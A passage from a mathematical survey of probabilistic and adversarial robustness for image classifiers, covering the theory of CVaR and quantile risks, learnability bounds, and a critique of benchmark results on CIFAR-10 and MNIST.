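Here $S$ is the region that the classifier labels 1, $S^c$ is the rest of the input space, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions of data with labels 0 and 1, weighted by how common each label is. Both integrals cover only correctly classified points, and a point contributes only if some of its perturbations cross the boundary. If perturbations have length at most $\epsilon$, the penalty comes from data within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, and a longer boundary usually has more data near it. Bungert and colleagues call the penalty a nonlocal perimeter because it measures the boundary using points some distance away.

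The worst-case risk splits in the same way, with a penalty equal to the share of data that is correctly classified but within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The original quantile risk does not split this way, because in the spike example the standard risk is ½ and the quantile risk is 0, so the penalty would have to be negative.

When $\Psi$ is concave and $\Psi(0)=0$, the penalty is also submodular, like ordinary perimeters, meaning that the perimeters of the union and intersection of two regions never add up to more than the perimeters of the two regions. With the quantile step, the penalty is not submodular, because two regions can each stay within the tolerance while their union exceeds it. The quantile loss is not subadditive for the same reason.

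### Why concave curves have a best classifier

Concavity also determines whether the existence proof works. The difficulty was the example of two overlapping balls, where classifiers with ever finer stripes do not converge to a hard classifier.

Bungert and colleagues avoid this problem by first allowing soft classifiers, with outputs $u(x)$ between 0 and 1. Limits of soft classifiers are also soft classifiers, so one with minimal risk exists. They then turn it into hard classifiers by assigning label 1 wherever $u(x)\ge t$, for some threshold $t$. If $\Psi$ is concave, the average risk of these hard classifiers over all thresholds is no higher than the risk of the soft one. Hard classifiers are a special case of soft classifiers, so none can have lower risk than the best soft one. Almost every threshold therefore gives a hard classifier with minimal risk.

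The quantile fails at the thresholding step. Suppose the two points are equally common and each lies outside the other's ball. A soft classifier with $u=\tfrac12$ throughout the overlap has zero risk, because each point's error probability is half the overlap's probability, which is below the tolerance of 0.9 times the overlap's probability. But any threshold gives the whole overlap to one label, so the point with the other label exceeds the tolerance and the risk is ½.

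For CVaR with the same tolerance, dividing the overlap evenly between the labels gives each point a loss of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. Giving all of it to one label results in a loss of 1 for one point and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. CVaR therefore favours a plain boundary over stripes.

The theorem holds for every non-decreasing concave $\Psi$, with or without the repair. It covers all the curves in the last section's table except the quantile step. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) still lists existence for the repaired quantile objective as an open question.

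The gap matters less in practice, where training sets are finite. If the noise is also continuous, a theorem by Lyapunov implies that hard classifiers can reach every combination of error probabilities that soft ones can, so a best hard classifier exists even for the quantile. The question remains open for infinite data distributions. Bungert and colleagues also prove existence for neural networks with soft outputs, provided that the activation functions are continuous and the weights are bounded. Without the bound, a network such as $\tanh(wx)$ can approach a sharp step as $w$ grows but never reach it.

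### What happens when the noise is small

For small $\epsilon$, the penalty is approximately $\epsilon$ times an ordinary boundary length, in which each piece of boundary counts in proportion to the density of data there. Bungert and colleagues prove this for smooth boundaries. If the noise is the same for every input and equally likely in all directions, the choice of operator affects only a constant factor:

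$$\sigma_\Psi=\int_0^1\Psi\big(\mathbb{P}[w\cdot\delta\ge t\epsilon]\big)\,dt,$$

where $w$ is a unit vector at right angles to the boundary. For worst-case training, $\sigma_\Psi=1$. For uniform noise in a ball with $d=3{,}072$ and $\rho=0.01$, the factor is 0.042 for the quantile and 0.048 for CVaR. These are the same percentages that measured how far random noise moves an input towards a flat boundary.

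In this limit, lowering $\rho$ therefore has the same effect as raising $\epsilon$. Training with the repaired quantile objective at $\rho=0.01$ penalises the boundary about as much as adversarial training with $1/24$ of the radius. At $\rho\ge\tfrac12$ the quantile's factor is zero, so the penalty disappears, while CVaR still has a factor of 0.014 at $\rho=\tfrac12$.

This result holds for one fixed boundary at a time. Showing that the best classifiers also converge requires a stronger notion, Γ-convergence, which lets the boundary change as $\epsilon$ shrinks. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves Γ-convergence for the worst-case penalty. If several classifiers share the lowest standard risk, adversarial training with shrinking $\epsilon$ then selects one with the shortest weighted boundary. Bungert and colleagues leave Γ-convergence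 of the probabilistic penalties to future work.

Morris and Murray study how quickly the best robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier. They measure the largest distance from a point in either classifier's region to the other's region, within a bounded part of the input space. If the class densities are continuous and their difference changes at a nonzero rate across the Bayes boundary, this distance shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. The bound covers adversarial training and, if minimisers exist, the repaired quantile objective, up to changes of probability zero. It does not cover CVaR, because the proof requires each point to either pass or fail.

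In high dimensions such a bound is almost uninformative. For $d=3{,}072$, halving it requires dividing $\epsilon$ by $2^{3074}$. Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be $\epsilon$. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, later proved that rate for adversarial training when the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a rate of $\sqrt\epsilon$ when it may have corners.

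A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the two rates come from. If the robust classifier cuts off a corner of the Bayes region at depth $h$, the boundary shortens by an amount proportional to $h$, which reduces the penalty by about $\epsilon h$. But the classifier then mislabels an area proportional to $h^2$, where the class densities differ by about $h$, so the standard risk rises by about $h^3$. The cut therefore lowers the total objective as long as $h^3<\epsilon h$, or up to a depth of about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Moving a smooth curved boundary inwards by $h$ also reduces the penalty, by about $\epsilon h$ per unit of length, but it raises the standard risk by about $h^2$ per unit of length, so it lowers the objective only up to a distance of about $\epsilon$.

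Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier examples in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. When the family of classifiers is flexible enough, a small $\epsilon$ moves the boundary only a little. The finite-data version is much less practical because it may need up to $1/\epsilon^{3d}$ training examples, which is more than $10^{13{,}000}$ when $d=3{,}072$ and $\epsilon=8/255$. The theorems also cover only worst-case training, so the dimension-free rates do not yet extend to the quantile or CVaR.

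### When the essential supremum and the supremum share a minimum

As $\rho$ goes to zero with $\epsilon$ fixed, CVaR approaches the essential supremum. For a given classifier, the essential supremum can still give a lower risk than the supremum, because it ignores isolated mislabelled points.

If any classifier is allowed, however, the lowest worst-case risk equals the lowest essential-supremum risk. Given any classifier, we can switch the label of every point whose label has probability zero in some small neighbourhood of that point. This changes the classifier only on a set of probability zero, so its essential-supremum risk stays the same. Every point's label now has positive probability in every neighbourhood of that point, so an attacker who can reach an error can also hit errors with positive probability by drawing at random. The new classifier's worst-case risk therefore equals the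 old one's essential-supremum risk.

This argument requires the noise to stay within the perturbation ball and reach every part of it. Where the balls of different examples overlap, their noise distributions must also assign probability zero to the same sets. Uniform noise on a ball of fixed size meets these conditions. In the first section's example of two data points on a line, the noise violated them by never landing in the gap between the points, so the minima differed. The two minima can also differ when the family of classifiers is too small to contain the corrected classifier.

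Under these conditions, Bungert and colleagues prove that the minimum CVaR risk converges to the minimum adversarial risk as $\rho$ goes to zero, with or without the repair.

### The right minimum with the wrong classifier

The classifiers that attain the minimum need not converge to adversarially robust ones. Bungert and colleagues show this with three points on a line, to which we can give concrete positions. Let $\epsilon=1$, with uniform noise:

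| Position | Label | Share of the data | Reachable interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/5 | $-1$ to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1/5 | $-0.1$ to 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

The last two intervals overlap between 1.5 and 1.9, so no classifier can protect both of their points. Leaving the point at 0.9 unprotected gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1/5. The best classifier assigns label 1 between 1.5 and 3.5 and label 0 between $-1$ and 1.

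Suppose the label at the single position 0.9 changes from 0 to 1. For $\rho\le0.2$, CVaR already gives the point there its highest possible loss, because 20% of its perturbations land in the overlap, so mislabelling the clean point as well does not increase its loss, even with the repair. Random perturbations of the point at 0 hit exactly 0.9 with probability zero, so its loss does not change either. But an attacker can move the point at 0 to 0.9, and the adversarial risk rises to 3/5.

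| | Standard risk | CVaR risk, $\rho\le0.2$ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial classifier | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Same, but with label 1 at 0.9 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

Both classifiers minimise the CVaR risk for every $\rho$ up to 0.2, so lowering $\rho$ below 0.2 never rules out the bad one. This matters because 1/5 of the data sits at the mislabelled position.

Choosing noise that can land on nearby data fixes this problem. Formally, any set that has probability zero under an example's noise must contain none of the data within that example's perturbation ball. Bungert and colleagues suggest drawing half the perturbations uniformly and half from the data inside the ball. The point at 0 then moves to 0.9 with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$. For $\rho\le0.1$, the CVaR risks of the two classifiers become 1/5 and 3/5, the same as their adversarial risks. When the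 noise meets the formal condition, any limit of CVaR minimisers also minimises the adversarial risk, after changes on a set of probability zero.

The example also shows a limit of the repair. Bungert and colleagues call a data point pathological if the classifier mislabels it but gets a large proportion of its perturbations right. They present the repair as a theoretical guarantee against such points. But they prove only that, in the limit $\rho=0$, for almost every data point that a best classifier mislabels, the classifier also mislabels a positive share of the point's perturbations. That share can be small, as in the example, where the bad classifier mislabels the point at 0.9 but gets 80% of its perturbations right.

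### Whether the family reaches ordinary training

Robey and colleagues describe their algorithm as covering the full range of robustness and illustrate one end of that range with a boundary that separates only the clean data. The original CVaR objective never reaches that end. At $\rho=1$ it is the average-case risk over the noise. If we extend the 0-1 curve $\min(p/\rho,1)$ beyond $\rho=1$, the objective becomes the average-case risk divided by $\rho$, which falls to zero as $\rho$ grows but is still minimized by the same classifiers.

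In the three-point example, a classifier can mislabel all three clean points, giving it a standard risk of 1, and still minimise the average-case risk as long as it makes no other changes.

With the repair, the objective for $\rho\ge1$ is

$$\text{standard risk}+\frac1\rho\,\Big(\text{penalty at }\rho=1\Big).$$

The parameter is now the inverse of a penalty weight rather than a tail fraction. As the parameter goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the best classifiers converge to those of ordinary training. The repaired family therefore runs from the standard risk to the essential supremum, which has the same minimum as the adversarial risk under the conditions above. The original CVaR family, like power means and tilted losses, starts at the average over the noise instead.

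### Experiments with the repaired objective

To test the repair, Bungert and colleagues adapted the training code of Robey and colleagues. For each image, their version estimates CVaR from 20 random perturbations, compares it with the clean loss and uses the gradient of whichever is larger. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.3$, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. Both objectives used the same settings, and the results are averages over three runs. For CIFAR-10 they were:

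| $\rho$ in training | Objective | Clean | Under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Original | 81.7% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | Repaired | 80.7% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | Original | 88.3% | 0.2% | 78.3% |
| 0.1 | Repaired | 88.2% | 0.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | Original | 90.0% | 7.2% | 80.9% |
| 0.3 | Repaired | 90.4% | 11.8% | 80.9% |
| 0.5 | Original | 90.7% | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | Repaired | 91.5% | 1.9% | 81.2% |

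On MNIST, clean accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.3% in every case. The largest difference on MNIST was in accuracy under PGD at $\rho=0.1$, which was 14.2% for the repaired objective and 8.9% for the original.

Bungert and colleagues conclude that the repair does not reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it. Clean accuracy and ProbAcc differ by at most about one percentage point with and without the repair, in no consistent direction, so it is hard to draw a stronger conclusion. The choice of $\rho$ matters far more than the repair. Training at $\rho=0.5$ gives a higher ProbAcc(0.01) than training at $\rho=0.01$, probably because 20 draws are too few for such a small tail.

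Results should also be similar if the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation. Its mean under symmetric noise then equals the clean loss, and CVaR is never below the mean, so taking the maximum of the clean loss and CVaR in the repaired objective changes nothing. The repair affects training only where the loss has a local peak at the clean image.

Bungert and colleagues also looked for pathological points in trained networks. They took every CIFAR-10 image that a network misclassified, from both the training and test sets, and drew 100 perturbations of each. The network misclassified all 100 for the vast majority of these images, but for some it classified most of the perturbations correctly, and sometimes nearly all of them. Networks trained with the repaired objective also had such images, and there was no strong evidence that they had fewer.

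Bungert and colleagues attribute this to sampling error in CVaR. That may partly explain it, but the three-point example shows that even an exact minimiser can have pathological points. The repair also acts only on training images, so it cannot directly correct errors on test images.

A nearly flat boundary would produce the large group of images with no correctly classified perturbations. Random noise hardly moves an input towards such a boundary, so most misclassified images stay on the wrong side. If most perturbations of a misclassified image are classified correctly under symmetric noise, the boundary cannot be flat and must curve around the clean image, as it does around the spike.

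## How many examples each objective needs

Training lowers the risk on a finite set of examples in the hope of also lowering it on new data. The number of examples this takes depends on the aggregation operator. For the quantile loss, that number can differ greatly between two nearby values of $\rho$.

### Learning from a finite sample

Suppose we want a classifier whose risk is within $\tau$ of the lowest in some class, and we accept a small probability $\beta$ of getting a worse one. If some finite number of examples is enough for each choice of $\tau$ and $\beta$, whatever the data distribution, the class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. For the 0-1 loss without perturbations, this number is roughly $V/\tau^2$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have $V=d+1$.

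A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the class. Training a neural network is proper because the result is always a network with the same architecture.

With robust losses, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, start from a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that for some classes with finite $V$, no proper learner works under the worst-case loss, however many examples it sees. The loss on one example depends on infinitely many perturbed points, so even a class with $V=1$ can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures on a large training set. When that happens, a predictor's success on the training examples is no evidence that it will succeed on new ones.

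### A class that a small tolerance makes easy

Robey and colleagues show that tolerating a few bad perturbations can remove this problem. For any constant $\rho_0$ below ½, they build a class that needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples at $\rho=0$, but only a constant number for $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. (Both numbers also grow as $1/\tau^2$.)

For $\rho_0=0.01$, the construction starts with eight points that all have the correct label 1 and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has 256 classifiers, one for each sequence of eight binary digits. If a classifier's digit for a point is 1, the classifier outputs 0 in a small region of that point's perturbation set. It outputs 1 everywhere else. Each classifier has its own regions, and each region has a probability of at most $0.01/8$.

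At $\rho=0$, a classifier fails exactly the points where its digit is 1, so the class produces all 256 patterns of passes and failures. At $\rho=0.01$, the regions are within the tolerance, so every classifier passes every point.

The second case is easy because every classifier in the class has the same quantile loss on any given example, so all of them are optimal. The constant number of examples is needed only to estimate the classifiers' common risk, which Robey and colleagues' definition of sample complexity requires.

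The gap between the two cases can be much larger than eight to one. If we make the regions smaller, the same construction works for any number of points, so the requirement at $\rho=0$ can be as large as we like. But the result covers only specially built classes, so it does not support the broader statement in the paper's introduction that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary training.

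### A hard class for every tolerance

That broader statement is false. Raman and colleagues prove that for every $\rho\in[0,1)$, there is a class with $V\le1$ that no proper learner can learn under the quantile loss, even when the noise is uniform on a ball.

The construction resembles the previous one, except that each point's perturbation set also contains a region of probability exactly $\rho$ in which every classifier in the class is wrong. This region uses up the whole tolerance, so any further error makes the classifier fail the point. With eight points and $\rho=0.01$, the regions where further errors occur have a probability of at most $0.99/256\approx0.4\%$. A classifier that fails a point is therefore wrong on at most about 1.4% of its perturbations, compared with exactly 1% for one that passes.

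The class again produces all 256 patterns, but its VC dimension is still at most 1 because it cannot label any two inputs from the additional regions in all four ways. If both regions belong to the same classifier, every classifier in the class gives the two inputs the same label. If they belong to different classifiers, no classifier labels both inputs 0.

To turn this into a proof that learning is impossible, Raman and colleagues use $3m$ points and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly $m$ of them. The data come from $2m$ of the points, but the learner does not know which. One of these classifiers has zero risk because it fails only on the $m$ points that never occur.

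The learner sees $m$ examples and must return a classifier that fails on $m$ points. At best, those failures are all on points it has not seen. But about half of the unseen points are in the data distribution, so on average the classifier fails on at least $m/2$ of the distribution's $2m$ points, a risk of ¼. With probability at least 1/7, the risk is above 1/8. Combining such classes for every $m$ gives a single class for which no finite number of examples is enough.

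Every correct label in these data is 1, so a classifier that always answers 1 has zero risk. This classifier is not in the class, but an improper learner can still output it.

The two results are compatible because each shows only that some class with the stated property exists. The failure probabilities are all below the tolerance in the class Robey and colleagues built, and at the tolerance or just above it in the class Raman and colleagues built. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 2% makes the eight-point version of the hard class trivial too, since every classifier then passes every point. The failure probabilities of real networks are unlikely to line up so exactly with a chosen $\rho$.

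The impossibility result also needs infinitely many perturbations. If there are only $N$, Raman and colleagues show that minimising the quantile loss on the training set works with

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{V\ln N+\ln(1/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

examples, where $O$ hides a constant factor. The pixel values of a digital CIFAR-10 image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each of the 3,072 values may change by at most 8, there are up to $17^{3072}$ perturbations, and $\ln N\approx8{,}700$. Learning is then possible in principle, but the guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning. The worst-case loss has a similar bound.

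### Objectives without a jump

The quantile loss causes trouble because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the failure probability $p$ passes $\rho$. Raman and colleagues prove that every class with finite $V$ is properly learnable if the loss is instead a function of $p$ with slope at most $K$. Minimising that loss on the training set is enough, with

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{VK^2\ln(K/\tau)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

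The proof uses a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. Averaging each classifier's answers over perturbations cannot increase this measure, and applying a function with slope $K$ multiplies it by at most $K$.

The mean has $K=1$. Under the 0-1 loss, CVaR is the ramp $\min(p/\rho,1)$, whose slope is $1/\rho$, so the theorem covers it for every $\rho>0$. But the main term of the bound grows slightly faster than $1/\rho^2$, so at $\rho=0.01$ it is more than 10,000 times as large as for the mean. The bound becomes infinite as $\rho$ goes to zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result because CVaR then approaches the essential supremum, the quantile loss at $\rho=0$.

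The theorem also covers the tilted loss at $t=10$, but with a slope of about 2,200 at $p=0$. The power mean's curve, $p^{1/q}$, is infinitely steep there, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A finite VC dimension is not always necessary either. For example, the classifiers that output the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ form a class with infinite $V$. If the perturbation multiplies $x$ by a random number between $-1$ and $1$, positive and negative multiples get opposite labels, so for any nonzero $x$ and $\omega$, the classifier is wrong exactly half the time. Learning is easy, as in the class of Robey and colleagues, because the noise removes nearly all differences between classifiers.

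### Training at a stricter tolerance

There is also a way to keep the quantile loss. The learner trains at a tolerance $\rho'$ that is stricter than the tolerance $\rho$ at which we evaluate the result. Raman and colleagues show that the classifier's quantile risk at $\rho$ is then at most $\tau$ above the lowest quantile risk at $\rho'$, given

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\left[\frac{V}{(\rho-\rho')^2}\ln\frac{1}{(\rho-\rho')\tau}+\ln\frac1\beta\right]\right).$$

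The proof places a ramp between the two steps. The ramp is 0 up to $p=\rho'$, then rises linearly to 1 at $p=\rho$. It is at least the quantile loss at $\rho$ and at most the quantile loss at $\rho'$. Its slope is finite, so with enough examples its average on the training set is close to its average on new data. A low training risk at $\rho'$ therefore implies a low ramp risk on the training set, then a low ramp risk on new data, and finally a low quantile risk at $\rho$. Only the proof uses the ramp, so training doesn't require computing it.

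In the eight-point example, training at 1% still cannot distinguish good classifiers from bad ones, but this no longer matters if we evaluate at 2%, where all of them pass. The number of examples needed then includes the factor $1/(\rho-\rho')^2$, which is 400 for training at 5% and evaluating at 10%, and 10,000 for training at 1% and evaluating at 2%.

If the learner minimises the worst-case risk on the training set, the same argument with $\rho'=0$ gives a guarantee for any fixed noise distribution on the perturbation set, even if the learner does not know the distribution. Exact adversarial training can therefore generalise in the probabilistic sense even when it fails to generalise in the worst-case sense, which fits the finding in *PRBench* that it usually improves probabilistic robustness.

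However, the guarantee is relative to the lowest worst-case risk, which may be high. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, that risk was 15.9%, while the lowest quantile risk at $\rho=0.01$ was 2.5% in 3,072 dimensions.

### An adversary who chooses among distributions

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who chooses one of $k$ noise distributions for each example. The loss on an example is the highest failure probability under any of the $k$ distributions. This is the average-case loss when $k=1$, and the worst-case loss over $k$ perturbations when each distribution contains only one perturbation.

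The learner draws $M$ perturbations from each distribution for every training example and minimises the sampled loss. If $M$ is at least of the order of $\tau^{-2}\ln(1/\tau)$, it is enough to have

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{V\ln(Mk/\tau)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The number of distributions appears only inside a logarithm, so giving the adversary many more choices requires relatively few extra training examples. It does add computation, because the learner needs $Mk$ perturbations of each example. For $\tau=0.1$, $M$ is about 230 times an unspecified constant.

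Ahmadi and colleagues extend the bound to infinitely many distributions if $k$ of them can represent the rest. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than $\eta$ between any distribution and its closest representative. Training on the representatives then adds at most $\eta$ to the error of the risk estimate. They apply this to randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to an input and takes a majority vote over the answers. An attack that moves an image by half the noise's standard deviation changes the probability of any event by at most 0.20. A low average error around clean images therefore limits the error around attacked ones, but the guarantee is weak unless the attack is much smaller than the noise.

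Another extension covers distributions whose density at every point is at most the highest density among $k$ representatives. That highest density is at most the sum of the $k$ densities, so each distribution's failure probability is at most $k$ times the highest failure probability among the representatives.

The same counting argument shows that the factor $1/\rho^2$ for CVaR is much too pessimistic. For any one example, a set of roughly $V/(\rho\tau)^2$ perturbations is enough to reproduce every classifier's failure probability to within $\rho\tau$, and hence its CVaR to within $\tau$. We can then count the ways the class can label these points. As in the bound of Ahmadi and colleagues, $n$ depends on the number of perturbations only through its logarithm. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore adds about 9 to this logarithm, whereas $1/\rho^2$ grows 10,000-fold.

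The number of examples needed must depend on $\rho$ to some extent. A region of errors with probability $\rho$ is enough to raise CVaR to 1, and up to $1/\rho$ such regions fit into one perturbation set. If each classifier has its own region, as in the constructions above, a class can produce every pattern on about $\log_2(1/\rho)$ points.

This argument works for any continuous curve, including the power mean's. Under the 0-1 loss, only the operators with discontinuous curves, the quantile and the essential supremum, can make a class with finite VC dimension impossible to learn properly.

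### A stability bound for gradient training

All these bounds assume that the learner exactly minimizes its objective on the training set. *PRBench* instead analyses the stability of stochastic gradient descent, meaning how little the trained model's loss changes if we replace one training example. A stable method has a small expected gap between training and test loss.

The analysis uses three constants. The loss gradient with respect to the weights has length at most $G$. For two weight settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gradients differ by at most $s\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+J$. The constant $J$ allows for sudden jumps and is zero for a smooth loss. After $T$ steps with a learning rate that falls as $1/t$, the gap is at most

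$$\frac1n+\frac{2G^2+nGJ}{s(n-1)}\,T.$$

If $J=0$, this falls to zero as $n$ grows. If $J>0$, a term of about $GJT/s$ remains however many examples there are.

Adversarial training has a positive $J$, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the box, where the gradient is different. *PRBench* gives $J=G+4b\epsilon$, where $b$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the network's output changes with the input. Noise training averages smooth losses over random perturbations, so it has $J=0$. The theory therefore predicts a smaller gap for noise training.

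The bound is useful only for rough comparisons. It assumes losses between 0 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. With tens of thousands of steps, the bound can easily exceed 1 and rule nothing out. The learning rate it assumes also differs from common practice. For example, Robey and colleagues kept theirs constant for the first 55 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

### The kink in CVaR

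*PRBench* also claims that CVaR has $J=0$. Its proof considers the term $(L-\alpha)_+$ for one perturbation. This term contributes to the gradient only when the loss $L$ is above the threshold $\alpha$.

If a tiny change in the weights lifts the loss from just below the threshold to just above it, the gradient jumps from zero to a vector whose length may be as large as $G$. The appendix bounds this difference by the larger of $G$ and $s$, but smoothness requires a bound proportional to the change in the weights, which here is almost zero. The argument therefore establishes only $J\le G$, and the term that does not shrink with $n$ remains. CVaR's predicted advantage over adversarial training is reduced to the difference of $4b\epsilon$ between their values of $J$.

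The calculation also omits the factor $1/(\rho M)$ by which the algorithm multiplies each gradient, where $M$ is the number of draws per example. With 20 draws, one loss that crosses the threshold can change an example's gradient by $G/2$ at $\rho=0.1$ and by $5G$ at $\rho=0.01$.

Exact CVaR may still be smooth if the losses over perturbations have a continuous distribution, because a small change in the weights then moves only a small share of the losses across the threshold. How smooth it is depends on how many losses lie close to the threshold, relative to $\rho$. This argument does not apply to the sampled version that networks train on, which uses 20 draws.

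### Measured gaps between training and test data

The measured gaps mostly match the prediction. The table gives the training score minus the test score, in percentage points, for 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform in a box of the stated size, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps. TRADES and logit pairing add a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, rather than the one with the highest cross-entropy, and has no such penalty.

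| Training method | Noise, $\epsilon=0.03$ | Noise, $\epsilon=0.08$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 4.8 | 6.2 | 0.04 |
| CVaR | 3.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| PGD | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| TRADES | 10.3 | 10.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| KL-PGD | 7.3 | 7.1 | 14.6 |

CVaR and noise training have much smaller gaps than PGD training. But for noise with $\epsilon=0.08$, noise training has a gap of 6.2 points, while logit pairing, an adversarial method, has 5.9. *PRBench*'s statement that CVaR and noise training have smaller gaps than every adversarial method is therefore not quite true.

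Standard and noise training have almost no gap under attack because their networks fail on nearly all attacked images in both the training and test sets, so the last column is less informative than it looks.

*PRBench* attributes the differences among adversarial methods to their penalties. If a penalty keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close together, the gradient changes less abruptly when the worst perturbation moves. This fits the large gap of plain PGD training. But KL-PGD, which has no penalty, has a smaller gap under attack than TRADES, so the choice of perturbations must matter too.

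*PRBench* reports probabilistic robustness only for images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network scores 99.6% on those test images, and adding its 11.4-point gap between training and test performance under noise would give a training score of 111%. The gaps must therefore be measured on a different set of images, probably all of them. In that case, the network would correctly classify about 95% of perturbed training images and 83.5% of perturbed test images. Its clean test accuracy is 83.8%, so nearly all of the gap would come from images that it already misclassifies without noise.

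## Image classifiers trained with these objectives

The PGD-trained network at the end of the last section misclassifies 16% of CIFAR-10 test images even without added noise. Two large comparisons of training methods disagree about which method is best, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat such images. Robey and colleagues include them when they compute ProbAcc, and they found CVaR training best. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents *PRBench*, leaves them out and favours adversarial training.

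### The 2022 comparison

Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They sampled noise uniformly from a box, with $\epsilon=0.3$ for MNIST and $8/255$ for the other two. They used an 18-layer residual network for the colour images. To measure ProbAcc, they drew 100 perturbations of each test image.

These are their main results for CIFAR-10. "Under noise" is the average accuracy on perturbed images. N-HMC is the power-mean method of Rice and colleagues, and DALE is an earlier adversarial training method from Robey's group.

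| Training method | Clean | Under noise | Under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| TERM | 93.2% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| N-HMC | 85.1% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 79.5% | 74.8% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 80.3% | 48.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
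| DALE | 84.8% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

CVaR training has almost the same clean accuracy as standard training and a ProbAcc(0.01) 9.4 points higher, but it gives no protection against an attacker. PGD training does protect against an attacker, but its clean accuracy is lower. Its ProbAcc(0.01) is only 2 points below its clean accuracy, so nearly all the images it misclassifies under noise are ones it also misclassifies without noise.

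At $\rho=0.01$, CVaR leads DALE by 5.7 points, although Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over every baseline. Their claim that the lead grows as $\rho$ falls is true for standard training, where it rises from 5.1 points at $\rho=0.1$ to 9.4 at $\rho=0.01$, but not for PGD training, where it shrinks from 8.3 to 6.2.

The other datasets leave less room for improvement. On SVHN, CVaR training has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for noise augmentation and 89.4% for standard training. On MNIST, CVaR training has 98.5% and PGD training has 98.3%. The two MNIST networks differ much more under the PGD attack, with accuracies of 26% for CVaR training and 94% for PGD training.

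In a separate experiment, smaller values of $\rho$ improved accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. The CVaR network in the table must have been trained with $\rho$ near the average-case end of the range, because it does no better under attack than a standard network.

### How strong the baselines were

Oddly, noise augmentation scores within 0.2 points of standard training in every column, even on noisy images. In *PRBench*, the same kind of training with the same noise clearly helps.

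Robey and colleagues may have picked a $\rho$ above 1 for CIFAR-10, which would turn their algorithm into noise augmentation with 20 draws per image. The large gap between the CVaR and noise augmentation rows would then be between two versions of the same method.

It is also unclear whether the TERM baseline tilts over training examples or over perturbations of each example. The original method tilts over examples, and the experiments section lists TERM as a variant of ordinary training, but the appendix gives $t$ as the parameter of the objective that tilts over perturbations. The results fit tilting over examples better. TERM has a lower ProbAcc(0.01) than standard training on all three datasets, which could easily result from emphasising hard images but would be surprising for a method that emphasises bad perturbations. Either way, these results are weak evidence against tilting over perturbations.

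N-HMC has the lowest ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10, although on MNIST its 98.2% is well above the 96.7% of standard training. Rice and colleagues had already found that estimating the norm reasonably well during training took too much computation on CIFAR-10, so the poor result there is probably due more to the estimator than to the power mean itself.

### PRBench and the case for adversarial training

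*PRBench* covers 222 networks trained on seven datasets, with ten architectures and 13 training methods. Its ProbAcc also uses 100 perturbations per image. The table gives its published results for 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. The column for noise of radius 0.1 gives results under uniform noise about three times as large as in training. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks.

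| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Noise, radius 0.1 | ProbAcc(0.01) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 89.8% | 3 |
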